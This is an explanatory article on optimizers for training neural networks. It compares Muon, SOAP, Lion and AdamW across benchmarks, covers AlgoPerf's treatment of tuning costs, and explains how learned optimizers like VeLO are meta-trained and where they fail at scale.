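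Muon updates only the weight matrices in the network's hidden layers. AdamW usually still updates the embeddings, the output layer and any parameters that don't form a matrix, so a "Muon run" typically uses both optimizers.

SOAP reaches a similar result differently. It keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, which record how the gradient's rows and columns vary together. It uses these averages to find a rotation that turns the patterns into separate entries. It then applies Adam's scaling to each entry and rotates back. In the example, the rotated gradient has the entries 9 and 1. Adam scales both to 1, so the first step is the same as Muon's. Later steps differ because SOAP tracks how large each entry has typically been. SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less.

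### What orthogonalization costs

One Newton-Schulz pass on a square matrix of width $m$ takes about $6m^3$ arithmetic operations. Training that matrix on a batch of $B$ tokens takes about $6m^2B$, by the six-operations estimate. Each pass therefore increases the arithmetic by a fraction of roughly $m/B$, which is large for small batches and negligible for very large ones.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested Muon in a setting where it adds a lot of computation. They trained language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters on batches of only 4,096 tokens. At the larger model's width of 384, five passes increase the computation for a matrix by nearly half. On the same amount of data, Muon's average loss over the run was 3–4% lower than AdamW's. But Muon processed less than half as many tokens per second, and when both trained for the same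 amount of time, AdamW's average loss was lower by 3–7%. Using three passes instead of five on the larger model cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss by only 0.7%.

In NVIDIA's tests, with a width of about 4,000 and batches of 25 million tokens, even 16 passes add about 0.3% to the arithmetic. Communication between chips is the harder problem at that size. Developers usually split a large model's matrices across many chips, but Newton-Schulz has to run on whole matrices. NVIDIA's software assigns whole matrices to individual chips and sends the updated weights while other computation is running.

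Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that kept the extra time per step below 10%, but not every team has kept it that low. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image-generating models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time at all four sizes.

### Lion, a rule found by program search

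People designed Muon and SOAP, but a computer search at Google found Lion, whose name comes from "evolved sign momentum". *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) treats an optimizer as a short program that takes in weights and gradients and returns an update. The search through possible programs had several parts, which *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also lists:

1. **Evolution from a known starting point.** The search began with an existing optimizer, changed it at random, and used each new version to train a small network. The best versions became the parents of the next ones. From time to time, the search restarted from the best program so far.
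2. **Pruning.** A quick check of each program's logic removed faulty and redundant ones before they used any training compute.
3. **Funnel selection.** The most promising programs went through tests on larger and larger tasks, because a rule that wins on a tiny network can fail on a bigger one.
4. **Simplification.** The researchers removed statements that made little difference to the result.

Even with a good starting point, a single search evaluated around 30,000 programs, according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). The resulting rule is shorter than AdamW:

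$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$
$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_t)$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

The sign function turns every number into +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, each weight moves by $\eta$ at every step, as it does in AdamW's first step. With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the latest gradient makes up 10% of $c_t$, which decides the direction, but only 1% of the stored average $m_t$. Unlike AdamW, Lion doesn't store a running average of squared gradients, which saves about 4 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters at 32-bit precision.

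In the 2023 paper, Lion matched or beat Adam on language modelling, and its advantage grew with the batch size. In some cases the gain was small or not statistically significant. Google adopted Lion for the model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

Later tests of Lion found little or no gain in speed. In Wen and colleagues' study, it was at most 5% slower than a well-tuned AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Lion has done better when combined with Muon. When Khona and colleagues used Lion instead of AdamW for the parameters that Muon doesn't update, average scores for coding and common-sense reasoning each rose by about one point, while the average for mathematics fell by half a point.

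A smaller search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found an update rule based on signs, but this one kept some of Adam's scaling. The search's trials lasted only 500 steps, so the rule may not suit longer runs.

### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al.) tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on language models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The training data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using training compute efficiently.

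The team tuned every setting of each optimizer for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, it retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, it tested only the leading optimizers, with settings extrapolated from the smaller models. In a check on AdamW, the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss from a full search.

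Weak baselines explained much of the earlier enthusiasm. Many papers compared their new optimizer with AdamW at the peak learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, 0.0006, which is far too low for a model with 100 million parameters. Raising it can double AdamW's speed, so a new optimizer could appear twice as fast without being any better.

| Optimizer | Speedup claimed earlier | Token speedup over tuned AdamW |
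|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | up to 1.4 on small models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| SOAP | 1.4 | up to 1.4 on small models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS and Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |

SOAP's designers had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the measured result.

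At 1.2 billion parameters, NAdamW did about as well as Muon and SOAP. NAdamW is AdamW with a small change to its momentum and needs almost no extra computation. Muon and NAdamW also no longer beat AdamW on benchmarks. After training on 193 billion tokens, the average score was 67.2 for AdamW, 67.0 for Muon and 66.7 for NAdamW.

The advantage of matrix methods grew with more data, although it shrank with larger models. Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and a similar method called Kron overtook it at eight times.

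Rankings also changed within a run. Some optimizers lowered the loss quickly and then levelled off, and the loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell. Small tuning errors could also change the order. Doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS on the 520-million-parameter model. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that no optimizer was best overall on models of up to a billion parameters. The ranking depended on model size, text length and task type.

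### Does the gain disappear in larger models?

Wen and colleagues used a formula fitted to 16 runs to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The prediction is weak evidence because it extrapolates so far from those runs, and some of the same researchers have since found a way to keep more of the gain.

Their method, Hyperball, replaces weight decay. In modern networks, normalization layers largely cancel the overall size of a weight matrix, so what matters is how far each step turns it. The same step turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay controls the size only indirectly, so Hyperball fixes it:

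$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot\operatorname{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta R\cdot\operatorname{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the update from AdamW, Muon or another optimizer, $R$ is the matrix's size at the start of training, and "Normalize" scales a matrix to size 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, each step moves the matrix by about 1% of its size.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) report that Muon with Hyperball had a token speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 1.1 times for ordinary Muon. The advantage grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model reached a loss 0.04 lower than the same-sized model trained with AdamW, but the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

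Hyperball could also reduce the compute needed to tune the learning rate. As models became wider or deeper, the best learning rate changed by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for optimizers with weight decay. Small proxy models should therefore give better estimates of the best learning rate for larger ones.

New versions of Muon need the same scrutiny as Muon itself. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a different change to Muon's weight decay and found that about 90% of the reported gain disappeared at small scale once ordinary Muon was tuned as carefully. The remaining gain was real and grew with model size, from 10% to 21% of the original gain.

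In NVIDIA's study, published in July 2026, Khona and colleagues trained much larger models, which used a mixture-of-experts design and had 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table shows the models' scores on knowledge tests (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and their average scores in three other areas.

| Model and optimizer | Batch (tokens) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Coding | Mathematics | Common sense |
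|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 50 million | 74.8 | 56.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion, AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72 billion, Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

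With the same batch size, the 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored 3.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 2.9 points higher in mathematics, with little or no difference elsewhere. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points higher with Muon in coding but 3.3 points lower in mathematics. Muon's training loss was lower for both models. The study doesn't convert these results into a speedup, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.1-times speedup that Wen and colleagues measured.

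SOAP at first diverged on an 8-billion-parameter model. The standard version recalculates its rotation only every ten steps and leaves out the latest gradient, so the rotation is out of date early in training. Recalculating it at every step with the latest gradient stopped the divergence. An improved version had a slightly lower loss than Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model.

The clearest advantage of Muon and SOAP was that they worked with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse when the batch size doubled to 50 million. Larger batches let more chips share each step, which saves weeks on a long run but doesn't reduce the total computation. Part of AdamW's disadvantage may also come from poor tuning, since the team didn't adjust its $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ for the larger batches.

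Batch size may also help explain why studies disagree. Wen and colleagues used tuned batches of at least 0.4 million tokens. In another benchmark, where most of the tuning was done with batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer, MARS beat Muon. Matrix methods seem to do better as batches grow, and developers of large models use very large batches.

### After fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss is only useful if the finished model is better. In November 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that Muon's advantage over AdamW can reverse. They pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with each optimizer, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, general instructions or music. In about 29,000 fine-tuning runs, they measured how well each model learned the new task and how much of its pretraining it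 forgot.

Muon always had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. It also balanced learning and forgetting better when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did so when there was more. On one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but at only 10 for the largest. Developers usually train on more than 10 tokens per parameter, so if the trend continues, AdamW would be the better choice for large models that need fine-tuning.

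The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and that the model is more likely to keep a correct answer if its score is far above the average wrong one, relative to how much the wrong scores vary. The ratio of that gap to that variation was higher for Muon when there was little data and higher for AdamW when there was a lot.

Ruan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters. Models trained with Muon did better after fine-tuning, even though pretraining had used at least twice the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters. But they measured only performance on the new tasks, while the Carnegie Mellon team also measured forgetting. Neither study tested models above 600 million parameters, so the question remains open for the models that developers sell.

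### What large models use

Most large models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer were trained with Adam or AdamW. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. Wen and colleagues add Llama 3 and Qwen3, and describe Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the notable exception. Moonshot trained it with MuonClip, a version of Muon with extra protection against instability.

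More developers have since adopted Muon. Ruan and colleagues list a 2026 DeepSeek model and GLM-5, from another Chinese developer, among the large models trained with it. Companies that keep their models closed rarely name their optimizers, so the publicly known examples are mostly open models. This adoption is evidence that Muon is practical at this scale, but the companies may have chosen it as much for its stability with large batches as for a token speedup.

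### How AlgoPerf charges for tuning

An optimizer that trains quickly but takes weeks to tune may save nothing overall. AlgoPerf, a public competition, tries to account for this. Entrants submit a complete training method, and the organizers measure how long it takes to reach a target result on several tasks, using the same hardware for every entry. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which had 18 entries and eight main tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation.

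The competition has two tracks:

- **External tuning.** Entrants supply ranges for their hyperparameters, which must be the same for every task. The organizers draw five settings per task and count only the fastest successful trial. They repeat this five times and take the median. The other four trials are free, but nobody gets more than five.
- **Self-tuning.** Each entry gets one run per task, with no outside help. It can adjust its own settings during the run, but any time spent on this counts as training time.

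Distributed Shampoo, a matrix method related to SOAP, won the external track. It cut training time by about 28% on average compared with a tuned NAdamW baseline (a speedup of about 1.4). Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track, where it was the only entry to beat the baseline, and cut training time by about 8% (a speedup of 1.09). It averages the weights during training, which removes much of the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise remove. It therefore needs no decay schedule, so nobody has to choose the length of the run in advance.

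The self-tuning winner was also about 10% faster than the external track's baseline on the seven tasks that both completed. It used one run per task, while the baseline had five trials, so most of its saving came from running fewer trials.

The averages make entries that missed a target look faster than they were, because the calculation assumed that they would have reached it just after the deadline. No entry reached every target, and the winners stood out mainly for being reliable.

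A new self-tuning round in 2026 added a language-modelling task. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching six of the nine targets. Second place went to an entry meant to test AdEMAMix, an optimizer with an additional, slower average of the gradient. The entrants had set the slower average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the longest task lasted only about 113,000, so in practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW.

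Muon's best entry came sixth of 13, and Lion finished near the bottom. Better hyperparameters raised Muon's score from 0.31 to 0.42, while splitting the orthogonalization among the four GPUs added only 0.04.

The organizers also tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. The table shows average speed, where 1 means reaching the target exactly at the time limit. For runs that didn't reach the target in time, the organizers used the learning curve to estimate how long it would have taken. DiLoCo runs AdamW in short stretches and applies momentum to the combined result of each stretch.

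| Optimizer | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as NAdamW with the best setting for each task, but slightly slower with one setting for all nine tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern on their small models. When they picked one of 23 settings at random, the average loss over the run was 14% above the best for Muon and 8% above the best for AdamW. When they used the best of ten settings, both were within 1%. A team that switches to Muon will probably use some of the compute it saves to test settings, unless it already knows which ones suit its task.

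## How does a learned optimizer work, and how is it trained?

AdamW, Lion and Muon are fixed formulas with settings that someone has to tune. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, which its designers train in advance so that others can use it on new models, ideally without tuning.

### The first learned optimizers

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea back to Schmidhuber's work from 1987 onwards on networks that change their own weights. In 1990, Bengio and colleagues proposed learning the numbers in a simple update rule. Runarsson and Jonsson replaced that rule with a neural network in 2000.

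The 2016 optimizer was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that keeps a memory from one step to the next, so it can learn something like momentum. It had two layers of 20 units. Every weight in the model being trained used the same LSTM but had its own memory, so the optimizer had the same number of parameters whatever the size of that model.

The team trained the LSTM on 100-step training runs of a tiny classifier of handwritten digits, which had one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The LSTM clearly beat standard optimizers with tuned learning rates on that task, and it still beat them when the classifier had 40 neurons or a second hidden layer. But it no longer worked well when the team changed the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its summed inputs. Meta-generalization, or how well a learned optimizer works on tasks unlike those it was trained on, has been a central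 problem ever since.

In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) built an optimizer that trained one kind of small image classifier in less time than tuned Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes a more general optimizer, which was trained on many kinds of task and could train new learned optimizers from scratch. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained its successor, VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer"), on about a thousand times as many tasks and with about a hundred times as much compute.

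### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop trains a model. At each step, the small network $f$ turns the gradient $g_t$ into an update $u_t$:

$$(u_t,\, h_{t+1}) = f(g_t, w_t, h_t;\, \theta), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the model's weights, $\theta$ is the learned optimizer's parameters, and $h_t$ is whatever the optimizer stores between steps, such as running averages. If $f$ only multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, the optimizer is SGD, and the learning rate is the only parameter in $\theta$.

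The outer loop, or meta-training, improves $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\big[\ell(w_T)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\hat G$$

$L(\theta)$ is the loss $\ell$ after $T$ inner steps, averaged over many training tasks. $\hat G$ is an estimate of the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the outer loop's learning rate.

SGD on the bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 100y^2)$ is simple enough to follow through one outer step:

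1. Start with $\theta = 0.010$ and both weights at 1.
2. Train for 100 steps with a slightly higher rate, 0.012. The final loss is 0.045.
3. Train again from the same starting weights with a slightly lower rate, 0.008. The final loss is 0.100.
4. Divide the difference in loss by the difference in learning rate. The slope is about −14, so a higher rate would lower the final loss.
5. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, raise $\theta$ to 0.0114.

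Training with the new $\theta$ gives a final loss of 0.051, down from 0.067. The outer loop then discards the trained weights, keeps $\theta$, and repeats the process on another task.

Training a learned optimizer looks a lot like tuning hyperparameters, and Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, say there is no formal difference between the two. The practical difference is the number of parameters. Random search can handle a few settings, but even the very small learned optimizer they designed has 197 parameters.

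### Why backpropagation fails over long runs

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient, works backwards through a calculation. In principle, it could work back through the whole training run and give the exact slope for every parameter in $\theta$ at once. Andrychowicz and colleagues applied it to only 20 steps at a time.

Memory is one obstacle, because backpropagation needs values from every step. For a model with a million weights trained for 20,000 steps, storing the weights alone would take 80 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

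The gradient can also explode. Each step of SGD multiplies $y$ in the bowl by $1 - 100\theta$, and the slope of the final loss contains the product of all these factors. After 100 steps at $\theta = 0.018$, the slope is −2.7. At $\theta = 0.021$, where training diverges, it is about 170 trillion, so large that a single outer step using it would ruin the optimizer.

In a real network, the gradient can become useless even if training doesn't diverge. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs started out alike but ended with very different weights, although the rates differed by only 1%. A graph of the final loss against the optimizer's parameters therefore becomes jagged, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the general trend. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz and Freeman, 2021)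 attributes this to chaos, which causes the same trouble in physics simulations.

Splitting the run into short segments and backpropagating through each one avoids the explosion. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) notes that most methods go back only tens of steps, while solving a problem from scratch may take 100,000 to more than a million. But short segments favour updates that reduce the loss quickly. In one test by Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the outer loop started with a nearly ideal learning rate for Adam, but with short segments it kept lowering the rate and made the loss worse. Population-based training had a similar problem when its learning rates collapsed too early.

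### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need only the final losses, as in the bowl example. Changing one parameter at a time would take 2,000 training runs per outer step for an optimizer with 1,000 parameters. Evolution strategies instead change all the parameters at once, by a list of random numbers $\epsilon$. The program trains one model with $\theta + \epsilon$ and another with $\theta - \epsilon$, compares their final losses, and averages the results of $P$ such pairs:

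$$\hat G = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i) - L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. If $\theta + \epsilon$ gives the lower loss, the outer step moves $\theta$ in the direction of $\epsilon$. Both models in a pair can start from the same weights and train on the same batches, so that chance differences between them don't hide the effect of $\epsilon$.

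The formula estimates the slope of the loss averaged over many optimizers close to $\theta$, which smooths out the jagged parts. Each pair measures the slope in only one random direction, however, so a good estimate needs many pairs. In a comparison by Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the gradient estimates from backpropagation were much less noisy than those from evolution strategies at first, but by the end of meta-training their variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher.

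Every pair still takes two full training runs. Persistent evolution strategies, or PES, can update $\theta$ many times during a single run. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, divide the run into segments and draw a new $\epsilon$ for each one. A change to the optimizer in the first segment also affects the loss in the third, which ordinary evolution strategies would miss if they treated each segment separately. PES therefore lets each perturbed model continue training from one segment to the next and keeps a running sum of its perturbations:

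$$\xi_k = \epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_k, \qquad \hat G_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_k^{(i)}\,\big[L_k^{+(i)} - L_k^{-(i)}\big]$$

The losses of the two models in segment $k$ are $L_k^{+}$ and $L_k^{-}$. Suppose the perturbations to one parameter in the first three segments are 0.002, −0.001 and 0.003. Ordinary evolution strategies multiply the third segment's difference in loss by 0.003, while PES multiplies it by the sum of all three perturbations, 0.004.

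Vicol and colleagues tested PES by meta-training an optimizer for a small image classifier. They split runs of 1,000 steps into segments of four, which allowed 250 outer steps per run instead of one. PES reached a lower loss than ordinary evolution strategies with the same segments, and its results varied less between repetitions. Its drawbacks are that using very many segments makes the estimates noisier and that the early part of each run was produced with older versions of $\theta$.

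### VeLO's two levels

A learned optimizer runs at every training step, and the compute it uses depends on how often each of its parts runs. VeLO runs a fairly large network once for each tensor (a block of weights, such as a matrix) and a tiny one once for each weight. Even a very large model has few tensors compared with its millions or billions of weights, so the larger network runs far less often than the tiny one.

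The large network is an LSTM with 512 units. Each tensor has its own copy of the LSTM, with the same parameters but separate memory, and the copies exchange a signal to coordinate. The tiny network has four neurons in each hidden layer.

| Part of VeLO | Inputs |
|---|---|
| LSTM, once per tensor | fraction of training completed |
| | whether the training loss is falling, flat or rising, over several timescales |
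| | statistics of the tensor's gradients and squared gradients |
| | number of dimensions of the tensor |
| Tiny network, once per weight | the weight and its current gradient |
| | running averages of the gradient over about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps |
| | a running average of the squared gradient, as in AdamW |
| | averages of squared gradients over the tensor's rows and columns |

In VeLO, the LSTM generates the weights of the tiny per-weight network by setting the proportions in which to mix a stored bank of ready-made tiny networks. Different tensors can therefore have quite different update rules, and each rule can change during training. An older design passed the LSTM's output to the per-weight network as extra inputs, which made that network slower.

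The tiny network produces two numbers for each weight, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *PyLO*, give the basic formula for the update as

$$\Delta w = \beta\, d\, e^{\alpha m}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small constants. VeLO also scales the update by a step size from the LSTM and by the overall size of the tensor.

VeLO developed a learning-rate schedule during meta-training without being programmed with one. Metz, Harrison and colleagues measured its step sizes on three small models and found a warmup followed by a decay. Step sizes for different tensors in the same model varied by up to six orders of magnitude.

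### Why the per-weight network must be tiny

VeLO took about 1.6 nanoseconds per weight at each step on one of Google's TPU v3 chips, 46 times as long as SGD. A model with 100 million weights on a single chip would therefore take about 0.16 seconds per step, compared with 0.003 for SGD. The time per weight grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tiny network, so making that network ten times larger would raise the time to well over a second per step. Enlarging the LSTM has almost no effect on the time once a model has more than about a million weights.

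VeLO also stores four full-size running averages, compared with AdamW's two. At 32-bit precision, that is 16 gigabytes per billion weights instead of 8.

The optimizer's overhead matters less when the rest of the training step takes longer, so, as with Muon, its relative size shrinks as the batch grows. Metz, Harrison and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add only about 2% to the compute for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, because each of 3,072 chips would update only its own share of the weights. They didn't train PaLM with VeLO. In the runs they did carry out, the overhead ranged from minimal to "2x the cost of training", and it was often high because the software repeated the optimizer's work on every chip.

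Better code can also make a learned optimizer run faster. Janson and colleagues rewrote VeLO's update step for Nvidia chips to keep intermediate results in the chip's fastest memory. With a batch of 32 images, this raised the speed of training an image classifier with VeLO from 50 to 191 images per second.

### How Google meta-trained VeLO

Meta-training a general optimizer requires a large collection of training tasks. None existed, so the VeLO team wrote a program that generates tasks at random by picking a network type and size, a data set, a batch size and other details. The tasks include classifying and compressing images, predicting text, and training other learned optimizers. Most tasks are tiny. A typical image classifier has up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 neurons and takes images up to 32 pixels wide.

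Some tasks took up to about 10,000 times as long to run as others. Timing a new task directly could take minutes, because the software first had to compile it. The team therefore trained another neural network to predict a task's running time from its description, and used the predictions to choose fast tasks more often.

Task augmentation adds variety by altering how a task behaves during training. One version multiplies the starting weights by a constant $c$ and divides them by $c$ whenever the model uses them. The model's initial outputs stay the same, but if $c$ is 1,000, an Adam step of a given size has only a thousandth of its usual effect. The learned optimizer must work with values of $c$ from 0.001 to 1,000. Other augmentations shrink the batch, lower the numerical precision, or apply each gradient several steps late.

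The team used ordinary evolution strategies instead of PES and trained every model to the end. This takes more compute per outer step, but it is simpler, requires less communication between machines, and makes it easy to target the final loss rather than the average loss over the run, which most earlier projects had targeted. Targeting the final loss gave better models at the end, but the loss can level off or even rise partway through a run, so a VeLO run hasn't necessarily failed when its loss stops falling.

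Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so a few tasks could dominate the average gradient. To prevent this, the team scaled each task's estimated gradient to the same length before averaging. An outer step usually combined results from tens of thousands of tasks.

Meta-training began with small models and short runs, since these give much cheaper gradient estimates, and moved on to harder ones. Such a progression is known as a curriculum. VeLO's had four phases:

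1. For about 17 days, VeLO practised on the smallest tasks, with runs of 200 to 20,000 steps.
2. The team moved to medium-sized tasks after tests showed that VeLO was becoming too specialized.
3. When some test runs began to diverge, the team returned to an earlier saved version and doubled the number of tasks per outer step.
4. VeLO still did badly on long runs, so the team raised the maximum length to 200,000 steps and added larger tasks.

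Building this optimizer, which itself needs no tuning, took a good deal of tuning by hand. People watched the results and changed the outer learning rate, batch size and tasks as they went, a process that Metz, Harrison and colleagues call "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". They had the resources for only one full-scale attempt.

Training the learned optimizer took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips around the world, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Google had installed many of these chips to run finished models, and they would otherwise have been idle. A central machine held the current $\theta$. Each of the other machines fetched a copy, used perturbed versions of it to train models, and sent back a gradient estimate. The central machine discarded estimates based on outdated versions of $\theta$ and fed the rest to Adam, a hand-designed optimizer, which updated $\theta$.

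*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. That figure probably reflects the chips' full capacity rather than the computation they performed, because the small tasks used less than 10% of the capacity of their matrix units. Some newer learned optimizers need far less compute. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was meta-trained with PES in under seven GPU-hours.

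The designers meta-train a learned optimizer once, and the compute this takes is separate from what each later user needs for hyperparameter search and the final training run. If VeLO gave a compute speedup of 1.1, users would have to apply it to runs that would otherwise take about 44,000 TPU-months in total before the compute saved in final runs equaled the 4,000 TPU-months used for meta-training. They would reach that point sooner if VeLO also let them skip tuning trials.

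### The number VeLO still needs

VeLO's designers said it would need no hyperparameter tuning. A user would do one training run instead of a series of trials, which would remove most of the cost of searching for hyperparameters and much of the staff time. This was largely true on small tasks like those VeLO was trained on.

The user still has to enter the planned number of training steps. VeLO uses this number to calculate the fraction of training completed, and the LSTM uses that fraction to determine when to start shrinking the updates. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) disputes that VeLO is free of hyperparameters and finds a critical one that needs tuning for each problem.

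Any schedule that lowers AdamW's learning rate to zero by the end of the run also requires choosing the length in advance. But VeLO works poorly if the planned length changes. Metz, Harrison and colleagues compared four ways of extending a finished run on 620 tasks. Continuing past the planned end gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases. The best approach was to keep VeLO's memory and enter the new total number of steps, but a single run planned at the full length still did better slightly more than half the time.

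VeLO also works poorly when it takes over training from another optimizer. During meta-training, every model started from random weights. When the team switched a partly trained model to VeLO, the loss immediately jumped. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning, which always starts from a trained model.

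## Do learned optimizers work on models larger than those they learned from?

VeLO was meta-trained only on small models because using larger ones would have been too expensive. Very few of them had even 25 million parameters, while large language models have billions. VeLO did well on small models without tuning, but it fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Newer learned optimizers train stably on models with 1.3 billion parameters, but users have to choose a learning rate again, which VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary.

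### VeLO on small models

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, including image classifiers and tiny language models. Each takes less than an hour to train on one chip. The tasks resembled those in meta-training, but the team designed them by hand to be more typical of real work. VeLO trained each model once, for 10,000 steps. The team then tried 15 learning rates for Adam and measured how many steps it needed to reach the same loss.

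VeLO was faster than Adam on every task. It was more than 4 times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on 14%. These speedups are measured in steps, so they leave out the extra time each VeLO step takes.

The baseline was also fairly weak, because this version of Adam had no learning-rate schedule. VeLO shrinks its updates towards the end of a run, so some of its speedup probably comes from having a schedule, which AdamW users can easily add.

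In a second, much harder test, the team compared a single VeLO run with the best of 1,000 NAdamW trials on each task, varying the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and schedule across the trials. VeLO did better on more than 85% of the tasks. This is strong evidence that VeLO reduces the compute needed for hyperparameter search on small models, although few people would run 1,000 trials for a model that trains in an hour.

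VeLO also did well on some larger and less familiar tasks. On five of six workloads from MLCommons, the industry group behind AlgoPerf, it matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials. It matched a hand-tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter model that plays 46 Atari games. On the smaller of the vision transformers it trained (image models built like language models), it matched or beat Adam settings that researchers had refined for more than a year. Getting such results in one run could save a lot of staff time.

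### Where VeLO falls behind

The same paper reports several failures, most of them on models or runs much larger than VeLO had practised on:

- **Vision transformers.** VeLO started to fall behind Adam at about 300 million parameters and was clearly worse at 650 million.
- **A 100-million-parameter language model.** Many runs diverged because values inside the network kept growing. A little weight decay fixed this, but it gave users another hyperparameter to set. With the fix, VeLO beat a tuned Adafactor on small batches and lost to it on very large ones.
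- **An 8-billion-parameter language model.** VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. It had a higher loss than an untuned Adafactor after the same number of steps, although its batches were four times as large.
- **Long runs.** On a network that predicts the energy of crystals, 46,000 steps with VeLO beat 184,000 with the tuned optimizer then in use. But at 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than that optimizer and worse than it had done itself in shorter runs.
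- **Reinforcement learning.** VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk less well than Adam did with default settings. With another training method, the robot only learned to stand still.

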